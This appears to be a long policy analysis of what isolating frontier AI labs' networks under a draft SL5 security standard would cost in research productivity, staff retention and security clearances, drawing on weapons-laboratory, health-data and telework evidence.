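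A METR survey from May 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much value people lose when they get new models late. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025, and twice as valuable in March 2026. If better models caused all of this growth and it was steady, someone whose models were three months behind in March 2026 would produce about 10% less value than someone with the latest ones. The loss would be 19% with a six-month delay, 35% with a year's delay, and 50% with no AI at all.

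These percentages are probably too high. Participants in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their gains, and METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey. He and colleagues also could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice, and a team can practice on an older model. The order of the results is more reliable than their size. With a year-old open-weight model, an organization recovers part of what it loses through isolation, and it recovers a little more with each month it cuts from its approval process.

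An organization can estimate its own losses before it disconnects anything, much as Cale proposes for websites. It could ask a few teams to rely on the internal assistant for two or three months and record each time someone switches back to an outside tool. The test should last long enough for postponed tasks to come due and include people who maintain old code as well as people starting new projects. Managers should count finished experiments rather than ask staff how much slower they feel, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

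## How do researchers work across a connected network and an isolated one?

Most organizations with an isolated network do as much work as they can outside it. Researchers write and test code on the connected network (the "low side"), where they can use search engines, install new packages and talk to colleagues elsewhere. They use the isolated network (the "high side") only for work that needs protected data, models or machines. They have to wait whenever something moves between the networks, and code they tested on the low side sometimes doesn't work on the high side.

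A developer following the draft SL5 Standard would have two such boundaries, one between the internet and the SL5 Network and another around each Weight Enclave, inside which only tested and signed code may run. Prototyping outside an enclave and running the result inside it involves much the same routine as working across two networks.

### From the low side to the high side and back

Suppose the invented researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model on a confidential dataset, using a method of her own. Her work would go roughly like this:

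1. She writes the code on the low side and tests it with stand-ins: a small public model and made-up data in the same format as the confidential data.
2. She submits the code for review. Software scans it and runs tests, and a colleague may read it.
3. The code moves up, over an electronic link or on a disc or tape that somebody carries.
4. She runs it on the high side with the real model and data, and reads the results there.
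5. If she needs any results on the low side, to repair the code or show them to a collaborator, she asks for permission to move them down. A reviewer checks that they give away nothing protected.

OpenSAFELY is a British platform for research on private health records. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind it, researchers develop their code on randomly generated dummy data, and the finished code then runs on the real records. Researchers cannot handle those records freely, and only summary results can leave. Health records differ from model weights, but unlike the weapons laboratories, the institute publishes how long its reviews take.

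Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has separate classified and unclassified computing facilities and publishes its instructions for moving files between them. Any user can get authorization to move files to the classified side, and files sent over a one-way electronic link typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes. Nobody reviews the files first, and users are responsible for checking their own for viruses. The older method, in which an operator carries tapes between the facilities, generally takes up to four hours. One nuisance is that the system replaces hyphens and spaces in file names, so a script that looks for the original name will fail unless the user packs the files into an archive first.

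Moving files down from the isolated network takes much more work. Most users aren't allowed to do it. Those who are must specify the kinds of files, get approval from a division or department head, and renew the account every year. The ordinary route accepts only text files, and images and films go through a separate process. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide for reviewers, the user leaves a file in a folder, then finds a reviewer from the pool assigned to her organization and tells them it is there. The reviewer copies the file to another machine to read it, and a second reviewer confirms the judgment. The system deletes rejected files. Approved files go down by tape, which takes another one to two hours. The laboratory doesn't publish how long the review takes, but it is probably the longest part.

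### Why results come down slowly

Mistakes are harder to undo when files leave the isolated network than when they enter it, because staff can find and remove a faulty or malicious file inside the network, but nobody can recall a secret that has left. Outgoing files are also harder to review. Software can test whether incoming code runs and scan it for known threats, but judging whether a column of numbers reveals a secret usually takes a person who understands the work, and there are few such people.

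Transfers are harder in machine learning because many of its products, such as trained weights and checkpoints, are binary files that a person cannot read. Under Livermore's rules, a researcher could move a text file of test scores off the isolated network, but not the model that produced them.

An AI developer's upward transfers may take longer than Livermore's 10 to 15 minutes, though, because the draft SL5 Standard's screening of incoming data would require a person to review some files in that direction too.

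The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives the best published timings for the downward review. Between July 2021 and October 2022 the service received 447 requests to release results. Reviewers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% took less than 10 minutes to review and about 95% took less than 30, so nearly all of the delay was time spent waiting for review.

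Those figures also cover only the time to the first answer. Two checkers look at each file and can approve it, reject it or ask for changes, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). A researcher who has to make changes must resubmit the file and wait again. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives a target of five working days for a response, and the UK's Office for National Statistics has a similar turnaround for its secure research service.

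A wait of several days matters less if the researcher can keep working. OpenSAFELY users can view their summary results inside the secure environment before anyone reviews them, so they can plan the next analysis. But they can't get help with a puzzling result, because OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* forbids them to describe unreleased results aloud, copy them onto paper or let someone look over their shoulder.

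### Faults that appear only on the high side

Tests on the connected network can only find faults that the stand-ins reproduce. Weapons laboratories often use proxy applications, small programs that imitate part of a larger one. According to the Exascale Computing Project (2020), an American program that prepared software for the largest supercomputers, one reason to write a proxy is that the full application is classified or under export control. Proxies leave out many features, and people can misuse them to answer questions they weren't designed for. McKinsey, Brink and Pearce (2026), in *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies*, give the example of an application with several computational routines whose proxy has only one. A change that works in the proxy can still break the routines it leaves out.

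Made-up training data would have similar gaps. A program that generates documents in the right format probably won't generate an empty one, or one a hundred times longer than the rest, unless someone programs it to. A small stand-in model may fit on a single chip, in which case the test won't run the code that divides a large model among thousands of chips.

Some faults depend only on scale. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes one from Livermore's El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer when it entered service. When a program starts on a very large number of nodes (the machine's individual computers), they all search the shared file system for the same libraries and Python files. This can overwhelm the file system, which delays the program and slows everyone else using the files. The problem would be hard to notice on a few nodes. Livermore uses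 a tool called Spindle to copy the files to storage on each node. Large training runs could have the same problem because they also start many copies of a Python program at once.

Livermore finds as many of these faults as it can before a machine moves to a classified network. El Capitan spent its first months on an unclassified network, where administrators had access from June 2024, and moved to the classified one in March 2025. R&D World reported that the laboratory had done the same with an earlier machine, Sequoia, and that researchers worked out the bugs in unclassified runs.

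England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), in *El Capitan Systems*, warned users that when El Capitan moved to the classified side, one of its file systems would start empty, with no data preserved. They planned full production for September 2025, about six months after the move. Some of that time went to development and testing that a new machine would have needed anyway, so the six months can't all be attributed to isolation.

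Before El Capitan arrived, teams prepared their programs on small machines with related chips. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) lists a series of these machines starting in 2020. The teams had no more than a handful of nodes until 2024, when they gained access to Tuolumne, a machine with 1,152 nodes. For about four years, they had no similar machine large enough to reveal faults that appear only when a program runs on many nodes.

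If our researcher's code fails on the high side, she can repair it there, with whatever tools the network has, or send the error log down and repair it on the low side. Suppose she needs five attempts, each requiring a new log. If each review took two days, as about half of OpenSAFELY's did, she would wait ten working days. With a good code editor, a debugger and an AI assistant on the high side, she might make all five in an afternoon, provided the fault shows up soon after the run starts. The quality of the tools inside the network therefore matters even to people who work mostly outside it.

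Faults at full scale also leave machines idle. Ten thousand chips at an assumed $2 an hour each cost $480,000 a day, so a team would want other jobs ready to run while somebody investigates.

### Defense teams that build low and deploy high

Software teams in the American military have other reasons to work on the low side, including better tools and ordinary offices. *Kessel Run* (Ward, 2019) describes an Air Force unit whose programmers worked on software for classified systems alongside a private company's staff, in a rented commercial office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In less than 130 days the unit installed an approved development platform on the military's Secret network at an air base in Qatar, then copied it to a second base. An earlier program to meet the same need had spent $430 million over ten years before the Air Force cancelled it.

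Ward's account shows that a team can write software for an isolated network without working inside it. But he is an enthusiastic advocate, and the earlier program also differed in its contractor, management and methods. The 130 days are the time it took to set up a platform, and he doesn't say how long a routine code change took to cross between the networks.

Other programs also describe their pipelines without saying how long the delays are. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that in its *CloudWorks* system, software written in an unclassified environment passes through a series of "evaluation stops" before it moves to classified ones. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, got approval for an electronic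 link between its unclassified and classified development systems. Staff had often transferred files by burning them onto CDs by hand. BAE Systems' *The lowdown on low-side working* calls moving tested code to the high side, meaning the classified network, one of the biggest challenges its client's teams face. The company, which sells such services, built a tool that transfers documentation and planning records along with the code, so that people on the high side can see why the code looks as it does.

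The lack of real data on the low side may hold teams back more than the transfers do. Stuart Wagner, then the Air Force's chief digital transformation officer, said that "the fastest and most reliable network for classified data" in his service was the US Postal Service, according to Federal News Network. His team learned this while collecting data for a week-long programming event that gave developers access to classified operational data they rarely see. The developers built working prototypes within the week. Over half of the projects continued, and one was in operational use three months later.

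Wagner organized the events and wanted looser data rules, so he had a reason to present them favorably. The teams could also use software that the Air Force would not normally have approved, and they had a week without other duties. The results make it plausible that access to real data greatly speeds up development, but they don't show that data alone produced the gain.

Official reviews have found that the military delivers software slowly overall. FedScoop reported on an assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Of 22 programs that described their methods as agile, meaning frequent small releases, 16 took longer than the expected six weeks per update, and 13 took more than seven months. According to FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems*, a later GAO report found that most of the major programs it reviewed still delivered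 far less often than commercial developers, some only after a year or more. These delays cover everything from contracts to testing. Neither account separates the time spent moving software between networks, so an AI laboratory can't use these figures to estimate the delay its own network boundary would add.

### What happens when the queue gets busy

Since few organizations publish their waiting times, a simple model helps to show how they behave. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers can clear 10 requests an hour, and write μ for that rate and λ for the average number of requests that arrive each hour. The reviewers are busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time. If arrivals and review times are both random, the average number of requests waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). A general result called Little's law says that this number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request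 spends in the system. Dividing by λ therefore gives the average time:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

| Requests per hour | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 hours |

In every row, a review takes six minutes on average. Going from 8 requests an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the reviewers' work but makes researchers wait four times as long. At 10 or more an hour, the queue never reaches a stable length. At 11 an hour, it grows by about eight requests in a working day. A laboratory could reach this range without hiring anyone, for instance if AI agents began submitting their own requests.

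The formula assumes a single queue, served in order, in which requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones) and that the reviewers together act like one fast reviewer. Each assumption matters:

- If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.5 requests an hour would fall from two hours to a little over one.
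- If five reviewers each took half an hour per request, they would still clear 10 an hour, but the average time would be about 47 minutes at 8 arrivals, because nobody can get an answer faster than a reviewer can read.
- If requests came in bunches, as they would before a conference deadline, people would wait longer than the formula predicts.

Reviewers have to check a request again each time they return it for changes. Suppose new requests arrive at rate λ, reviewers can check them at rate μ, and a fraction r are returned and resubmitted at once. The average total time a request spends in review is then 1/(μ(1 − r) − λ). With 8 new requests an hour and capacity to check 10, returning one in ten raises the average from 30 minutes to an hour. Returning one in five uses all of the reviewers' capacity, and the backlog grows without limit.

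The formula doesn't explain OpenSAFELY's delays. The service was receiving a little over 40 requests a month by late 2022. Even if two checkers had each spent half an hour on every request, the work would have taken about 40 hours a month, and the Bennett Institute had trained more than 40 checkers by 2023. The checkers probably had enough hours in total but fitted reviews around other jobs, so a request waited until two of them were free. A laboratory whose reviewers are also its senior researchers can expect similar delays, even when it receives few requests.

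### Shortening the wait

Adding reviewers helps most when the queue is nearly full. At 9.5 requests an hour, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from two hours to 40 minutes. But reviewers can be hard to find. OpenSAFELY's checkers must complete formal training and pass an exam, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's reviewers must be able to judge the content of every file their pool receives. Under the laboratory's older *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, each directorate could move files down only once it had refilled its pool of reviewers and updated its transfer policy.

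Dividing reviewers among compartments slows review even if their number stays the same. If the 10-an-hour team splits into two that each clear five, and each receives half of the 8 hourly requests, the average time doubles to an hour because one team sometimes sits idle while the other has a backlog. Livermore has this kind of restriction, since reviewers may only examine files from users assigned to their own pool.

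Some material can skip review. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs) Program Information and User's Guide* (1995) describes subject areas that the Department of Energy had declared free of classification concerns, so documents about them needed no classification review. An AI laboratory could do something similar for file types with fixed content, such as a report that a run has finished or crashed. If this removed a fifth of the requests from a queue receiving 9.5 an hour, the average time a request takes would fall from two hours to 25 minutes.

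The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the easiest files to approve in advance are also the quickest to review. At OpenSAFELY, only about 5% of requests took more than half an hour, but those taking 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of the reviewers' time. In AI research, the difficult cases would include training curves and comparisons between methods, which researchers often want to discuss with outsiders but which may reveal what the laboratory is protecting.

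Automated checks can remove some of the reviewers' work on code, and they help even more if researchers can run them before submitting, because code that would fail then never enters the queue. For releasing results, OpenSAFELY requires its users to take training, check their own files first, and explain on a form what each file shows. It also asks them to request releases sparingly, mostly for final results. That keeps responses to requests quick, but outside collaborators see less of the work while it can still change.

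A realistic replica of the isolated system on the connected network reduces how often work has to cross between the two. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment (Level-2 Milestone 7907)* reports that the laboratory placed similar small test machines on its classified and unclassified networks so that teams could prepare their programs on either one. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* reported that Tuolumne, an unclassified companion to El Capitan that is larger than those test machines, would have 10% to 15% of El Capitan's performance. An AI laboratory could build a connected cluster of that relative size, run a public model similar in design to its own, and add to its made-up data every oddity that has caused a failure on the isolated network. Faults that appear only on the full machine would still get through,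 and the replica's chips would not be available for protected work.

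## What does on-site-only work do to output and retention?

Work that cannot move to a connected network has to happen in the approved room. Studies of ordinary offices suggest that full-time attendance does little harm to output by itself but makes people more likely to quit. Secure rooms also prevent people from working at home in the evenings and at weekends, which matters more in machine learning because training runs can fail at any hour.

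### Working in the room

People who work in a SCIF leave their phones outside and can use the protected network only while inside. Thiergart and colleagues propose banning wireless devices from Red Zones. Read literally, the ban would also cover Bluetooth hearing aids and glucose monitors, so a researcher who depends on one would need an exception. If a school calls about a researcher's child, someone outside has to take the message and fetch the researcher.

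A company cannot add Red Zone desks just by renting another office floor, because the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing, radio shielding and motion sensors. Guards must be able to answer an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is lying out, or 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. If a laboratory hires faster than it builds secure space, people will have to share desks or work in shifts. Most researchers will also want a second desk outside, for the web and video calls.

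On-site-only work may be only an irritation for someone who lives alone near the office and keeps regular hours. But a father who leaves at four to collect his children and usually starts work again at eight can't work in the evening unless he drives back, and the two-person rule means somebody else has to be there too. If he has a mild cold, he can either go in and risk infecting his colleagues or stay home and do something else. At a conference he cannot look at his own results, even to answer a question about them.

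A researcher who can only reach the protected network on site can still read papers, write, or test code on a public model at home. How much he loses depends on how much of his week needs that network.

### When a training run fails at night

Large training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant human intervention.

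Suppose staff are present from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays and failures are equally likely at any hour. About 70% of failures then happen when nobody is there. In a 168-hour week, the probability that a failure falls in a given empty stretch of g hours is g/168, and such a failure waits g/2 hours on average until staff return. The average wait over all failures is therefore the sum of g²/336 over the empty stretches. With four weeknights of 14 hours and a weekend of 62, that is nearly 14 hours, most of it due to the weekend.

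| When people are in the room | Average wait before anyone can act |
|---|---|
| Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 13.8 hours |
| Every day, 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 4.1 hours |
| Every day, 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. | 1.3 hours |
| Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., with staff on call an hour away | 0.7 hours |
| Around the clock | None |

At Meta's rate of three serious failures in 54 days, the weekday schedule would leave the machines idle for about 41 hours, or 3% of the time. That idle time would cost more than $800,000 on 10,000 chips at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. On-call staff can help only if an alert can leave the isolated network, and two people then have to drive in.

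Keeping two people in the room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs, or about ten after holidays and illness. At an assumed $500,000 each, ten people would cost $5 million a year, compared with about $175 million for the chips. A developer with one huge run would probably pay this readily.

Night operators are less able to rescue small experiments, which usually fail because the researcher's new code has a bug. An operator who has never seen the code can do little more than restart it. If the researcher could log in from home, she could fix the bug at ten in the evening and have a result by morning. When she can only work on site, she finds the failure at nine the next morning, and a one-night experiment takes two nights. An AI agent inside the network could make some of these repairs, if the laboratory trusts it to change code unsupervised.

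### What intelligence agencies learned

Intelligence agencies have considered how much work they can move out of secure rooms, known as SCIFs. For the RAND report *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of telework, examined seven federal agencies whose staff work outside government facilities, and interviewed people at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps. They found that no law stops intelligence agencies from doing unclassified work outside SCIFs. The obstacles were agency policies, missing technology, and managers' doubts about people they could not see.

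Weinbaum and colleagues listed higher retention, fewer security clearances and lower electricity use among the possible savings. They also listed new costs, including remote log-on and tools for moving files between systems, and concluded that agencies might not save money overall. They advised agencies to decide which unclassified functions should move to unclassified systems, so that staff could reach them from anywhere, and to write clear guides to what each category of information covers.

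An AI laboratory would need similar guides. A researcher who cannot tell whether her notes reveal a protected method will either leave them in the room and lose the evening's work, or take them home and risk a leak.

*The Future of the IC Workforce* (Intelligence and National Security Foundation, 2021) reports that quarantine rules, occupancy limits and social distancing pushed intelligence agencies into remote work during the pandemic. This was difficult at first for organizations that mostly handle classified information in secure facilities (SCIFs). A laboratory with all its researchers in a few sealed rooms would face the same problem in an epidemic, or after a flood or a fire.

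The National Security Agency built an unclassified environment that thousands of its staff used during the pandemic, some in person and some remotely. FedScoop quoted Guzman, an agency official, as saying that employees "can be and have been more productive". She also said the agency had to rely on commercial software because it could not have built its own tools fast enough. Guzman was describing her own agency's project and gave no measurement to support the productivity claim. The staff did only work that could be unclassified, so their experience is weak evidence about classified work.

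Other writers on the subject mostly wanted the change to last. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, recommended in *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) that leaders give up an "entrenched culture of insulation" and equip people to work from any location. MITRE also pointed out that the RAND study had considered telework by government employees only, which leaves out the contractors who do much of the intelligence work. In its white paper *Reimagining Unclassified Work and Platforms*, USGIF, an association for the geospatial intelligence field, looked for practices from the period that were worth keeping.

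An opinion piece in The Hill suggested that intelligence staff might be able to do some work outside secure facilities because much of their raw material, including satellite images and phone tracking data, is now public or on sale. A frontier developer is in a different position because the model its researchers study is itself secret. Researchers who train or fine-tune that model could move less of their work out than an analyst who reads foreign newspapers. Researchers who build tools or test ideas on small public models could move more.

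The accounts above rest on interviews and opinion, and none of them gives a figure for output. In *Understanding Government Telework*, Weinbaum, Triezenberg and colleagues advised agencies to measure their telework programs against set goals and to judge employees by what they deliver. Good published data of this kind from SCIF-based staff would be more useful here than anything from ordinary offices.

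### Hybrid work and departures

*Hybrid Working from Home Improves Retention without Damaging Performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) describes a six-month randomized trial of office attendance at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, with 1,612 employees, including software engineers. Whether employees were born on an odd or even date determined whether they could work from home two days a week or had to come in all five days.

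About 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, and none in the lines of code engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

Hybrid work cut quits by a third compared with full attendance, so returning to full attendance would raise them by half, or 24 more departures per thousand people in six months. The effect was clearest among women, people with long commutes, and non-managers.

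Studies of American companies that ordered people back to the office also found more departures. Ding, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain*, followed the LinkedIn histories of more than three million technology and finance workers. Turnover rose by about 14% after a mandate, and by more among women, senior staff and skilled staff. Vacancies also took about 23% longer to fill.

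Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, used résumé data to compare Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX with what they would probably have looked like without their return-to-office mandates. Relative to that estimate, the share of senior staff fell by roughly 4 percentage points at Apple, 5 at Microsoft and 15 at SpaceX, which had the strictest mandate. Many of those who left went to large competitors, which would be a bigger concern for an AI developer than for most companies.

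These two studies are weaker evidence than the trial because companies choose when to issue a mandate, and some do it when they are already in trouble or would not mind losing staff. Three companies are also too few to show that a stricter mandate does more harm, and SpaceX differed from the others in many ways. The studies also disagree about who leaves. Managers at Trip.com did not clearly value hybrid work, while senior Americans seem to have left because they lost it. Senior people at American technology companies may have had better offers elsewhere.

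*Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) estimates, from the choices American technology workers made between real job offers, that they would on average give up about 25% of their pay for a job that was partly or fully remote. Someone who valued remote work that much would need a raise of about a third to accept a fully on-site job. For a thousand researchers paid an assumed $1 million each, those raises would total over $300 million a year.

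The actual cost would probably be much smaller. The same researchers found that remote jobs did not pay less than similar office jobs, so employers don't seem to pay extra for office attendance. Many frontier researchers already choose to spend most of the week in the office, so they would give up less than the average worker in the study.

### What people gain from sitting together

Having everyone on site can also help people, especially those who are still learning. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American company with two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers whose whole team sat in one building got about 22% more online comments on their code than those with a teammate in the other building. The gap mostly disappeared when the offices closed for the pandemic, which suggests that sitting together had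 caused it.

Engineers who sat together also wrote less code, particularly the senior ones, who spent some of their time helping colleagues. An organization that measured only output over a few months would conclude that sitting together made engineers less productive.

In *Work from Home and Productivity*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2023) found that productivity fell when more than 10,000 skilled employees of an Indian technology company went fully remote during the pandemic. The employees worked longer hours at home and produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. They also spent more of the day in meetings and got less coaching. But the change was sudden, many had children at home, and everyone was remote all the time, whereas Trip.com employees were in the office together three days a week.

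Together, these studies suggest that requiring people to come in is unlikely to lower output much, and it might raise output for new staff. An isolated laboratory could lose that benefit, though, if it seats people by compartment and the colleague at the next desk isn't allowed to look at their code.

### How far the office evidence carries over

The workers in all these studies kept their phones and internet access. Trip.com employees who came in five days a week could still check messages from home at night. Engineers in a Red Zone lose more than the option to work from home, so the difference in quits at Trip.com is more likely to understate the effect on them than to overstate it.

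But frontier laboratories can give researchers reasons to stay that a travel company can't. The researchers are unusually well paid, and the computing they need exists in only a few places. Some also think the security is important and would accept more discomfort for it. Such people would be a minority in most companies, but they may not be in a laboratory that has just decided to protect itself from foreign governments.

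The loss from extra departures can still be estimated roughly. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers normally leave each year. The 14% increase that Ding and colleagues found would mean 14 more departures a year, and the 50% increase implied by the trial would mean 50 more. If replacing each person takes six months of a researcher's work, the laboratory loses 7 to 25 researcher-years annually, or 0.7% to 2.5% of its capacity. The loss would be larger if the people who left were the most experienced, as the American studies suggest. These figures cover only the loss of remote work, and the other security rules could drive away more people.

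A laboratory could run its own trial before it builds anything, and finished experiments would be a better measure than departures. With 400 researchers split into two equal groups, the Trip.com rates would produce about 14 departures in one group and 10 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the SL5 Task Force also seem to want such measurements. Their proposed research topics include "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity", according to a page from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers under mentors.

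### Would researchers have to live beside the data center?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in practice mean putting research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to the French technology site Clubic. He also doubted that the added security would justify the burden for one company acting alone, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. The draft SL5 Standard, however, allows protected offices in cities such as San Francisco to be on the same isolated network.

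Adler disagrees with Thiergart and colleagues about which connections an isolated data center can have. Adler's conclusion follows if the data center can have no link to anywhere else, because researchers would then have to be there to use its machines. Thiergart and colleagues rule out only links to outside networks, so a researcher in San Francisco could use chips in Iowa over an encrypted line.

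The arrangement works only if the encryption withstands the most capable states. For nearby links, the draft also requires hardened conduit with alarms, which would be hard to lay across half a continent. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance connections can be secured against such attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, they note, training spread over several sites would have to rely on carrying encrypted drives. That would also undermine the city offices, since nobody can work interactively by sending drives back and forth, and Adler would be right about the strictest level of security.

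If the links hold, a researcher would gain little under the draft's rules by moving next to the data center. She cannot program interactively inside a Weight Enclave wherever she lives, so she would submit the same signed code from Iowa as from California. Only the people who repair the hardware, guard the building and carry drives between sites must be there.

Asking research staff to move would disrupt an organization far more than asking them to come into an office. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved its economic research agency and a research funding agency from Washington to Kansas City. Nearly two-thirds of the employees it told to relocate had declined or not replied by the deadline that July. In *Agency Relocations* (2022), the Government Accountability Office found that both agencies shrank and became less productive for a time. Two years later they had largely recovered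 their size and output, but most of their employees were new.

AI researchers can probably change jobs even more easily than government economists, because competing laboratories are hiring in the cities where they already live. Better pay than a government agency can offer would keep some of them. A data center within commuting distance of a large city would mean they didn't have to move, but power and land are harder to find there.

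Developers can also avoid both the move and the secure office by isolating only their models. OpenAI has done this. Clubic reported that its researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models in training can access only an offline copy of the web. Adler's objection doesn't apply to that arrangement.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a middle option. Researchers would get locked-down laptops with no USB ports or printer output, which could only authenticate the user and open a secure tunnel to the company's research system. Since data could leave only through the screen and keyboard, stealing something as large as model weights would be very slow. The company could also watch for unusual activity and lock a suspicious machine remotely.

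Such laptops would let a researcher work off site in the evenings, on sick days and during conference trips. But the tunnel has to cross an outside network, so the system would no longer be air-gapped. Someone looking over her shoulder in a hotel could also read a research idea off the screen, however well the laptop protected the weights.

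## Who would be allowed in, and how long would clearance take?

The invented researcher has so far been allowed into the protected room, but whether she really would be depends on who vets her. If the US government vetted her, as it does staff at weapons laboratories and defense contractors, almost nobody without American citizenship could enter, and citizens would wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. If the laboratory vetted people itself, it could admit them regardless of nationality, and probably sooner, but nobody has settled how to vet them well enough.

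### How a clearance works

A security clearance is a government decision, made after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. Applicants need a sponsor, either a federal agency or a company with a classified contract, and a company can usually sponsor only staff who need access for that contract. This is an obstacle for AI developers, because the models and methods a company develops for itself are ordinarily not classified. A laboratory that wanted to clear its whole research staff would need a very broad contract or a new law.

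Once an applicant has a sponsor, the process has four stages:

1. **Initiation.** The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and police record.
2. **Investigation.** Investigators check records and, for the higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).
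3. **Adjudication.** Officials weigh the findings against a set of guidelines and decide.
4. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks search official records for new problems for as long as the person holds the clearance.

Continuous vetting has replaced investigating everyone again every few years, and it raises many more questions for officials to resolve. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026), a GAO director, told Congress that the alerts officials have to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances, contractors complain that an open alert can stop an employee from joining a new program and that nobody can tell them how long it will take to resolve. In a laboratory with many compartments, an alert could delay a researcher each time she changed projects.

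The Defense Department and most other agencies use three clearance levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Access to the intelligence that SCIFs protect requires a further approval on top of a Top Secret investigation. The Energy Department has its own L and Q clearances for information about nuclear weapons. Under the government's current standards, an L requires the same tier of investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q the same as a Top Secret. The draft SL5 Standard models its protected rooms on SCIFs, so Top Secret is the closest comparison for a researcher working in one of those rooms.

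### Citizenship and other obstacles

Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Permanent residents (green card holders) don't qualify, however long they have lived in the country. They can qualify by becoming citizens, but they usually have to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

The one narrow exception is that an agency with compelling reasons can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The agency has to be able to investigate the person's last ten years, and it can't show them anything the government would not release to their country. Contractors' employees can get this access only up to the Secret level, which rules out nuclear weapons data and most intelligence. The exception might help a laboratory keep an irreplaceable British engineer on one project, but a team with dozens of Chinese and Indian citizens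 couldn't rely on it.

Citizens can also be delayed or denied. The concerns in the adjudicators' guidelines include foreign influence, loyalty to another country, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and dishonesty on the form. Foreign influence would probably cause the most delay at an AI laboratory. A naturalized researcher whose parents live in Beijing is eligible, but officials have to judge whether a foreign government could pressure her through them, and American investigators can't easily interview their neighbors.

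Drug use is a more ordinary obstacle. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including recreational marijuana, even in states such as California that allow it. Adjudicators often forgive past use if the applicant has stopped and is honest about it. Hiding it on the form may hurt an applicant more than admitting it.

Foreign staff can lose access even where nobody needs a clearance. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department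 withdrew the order on 30 June, but only for those two models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

The order used export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company can apply for a license for each employee, but the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of partner countries can see some controlled technology without a license, but nationals of China have no comparable exception. The government's policy is to refuse them licenses for technology on the separate list of military items.

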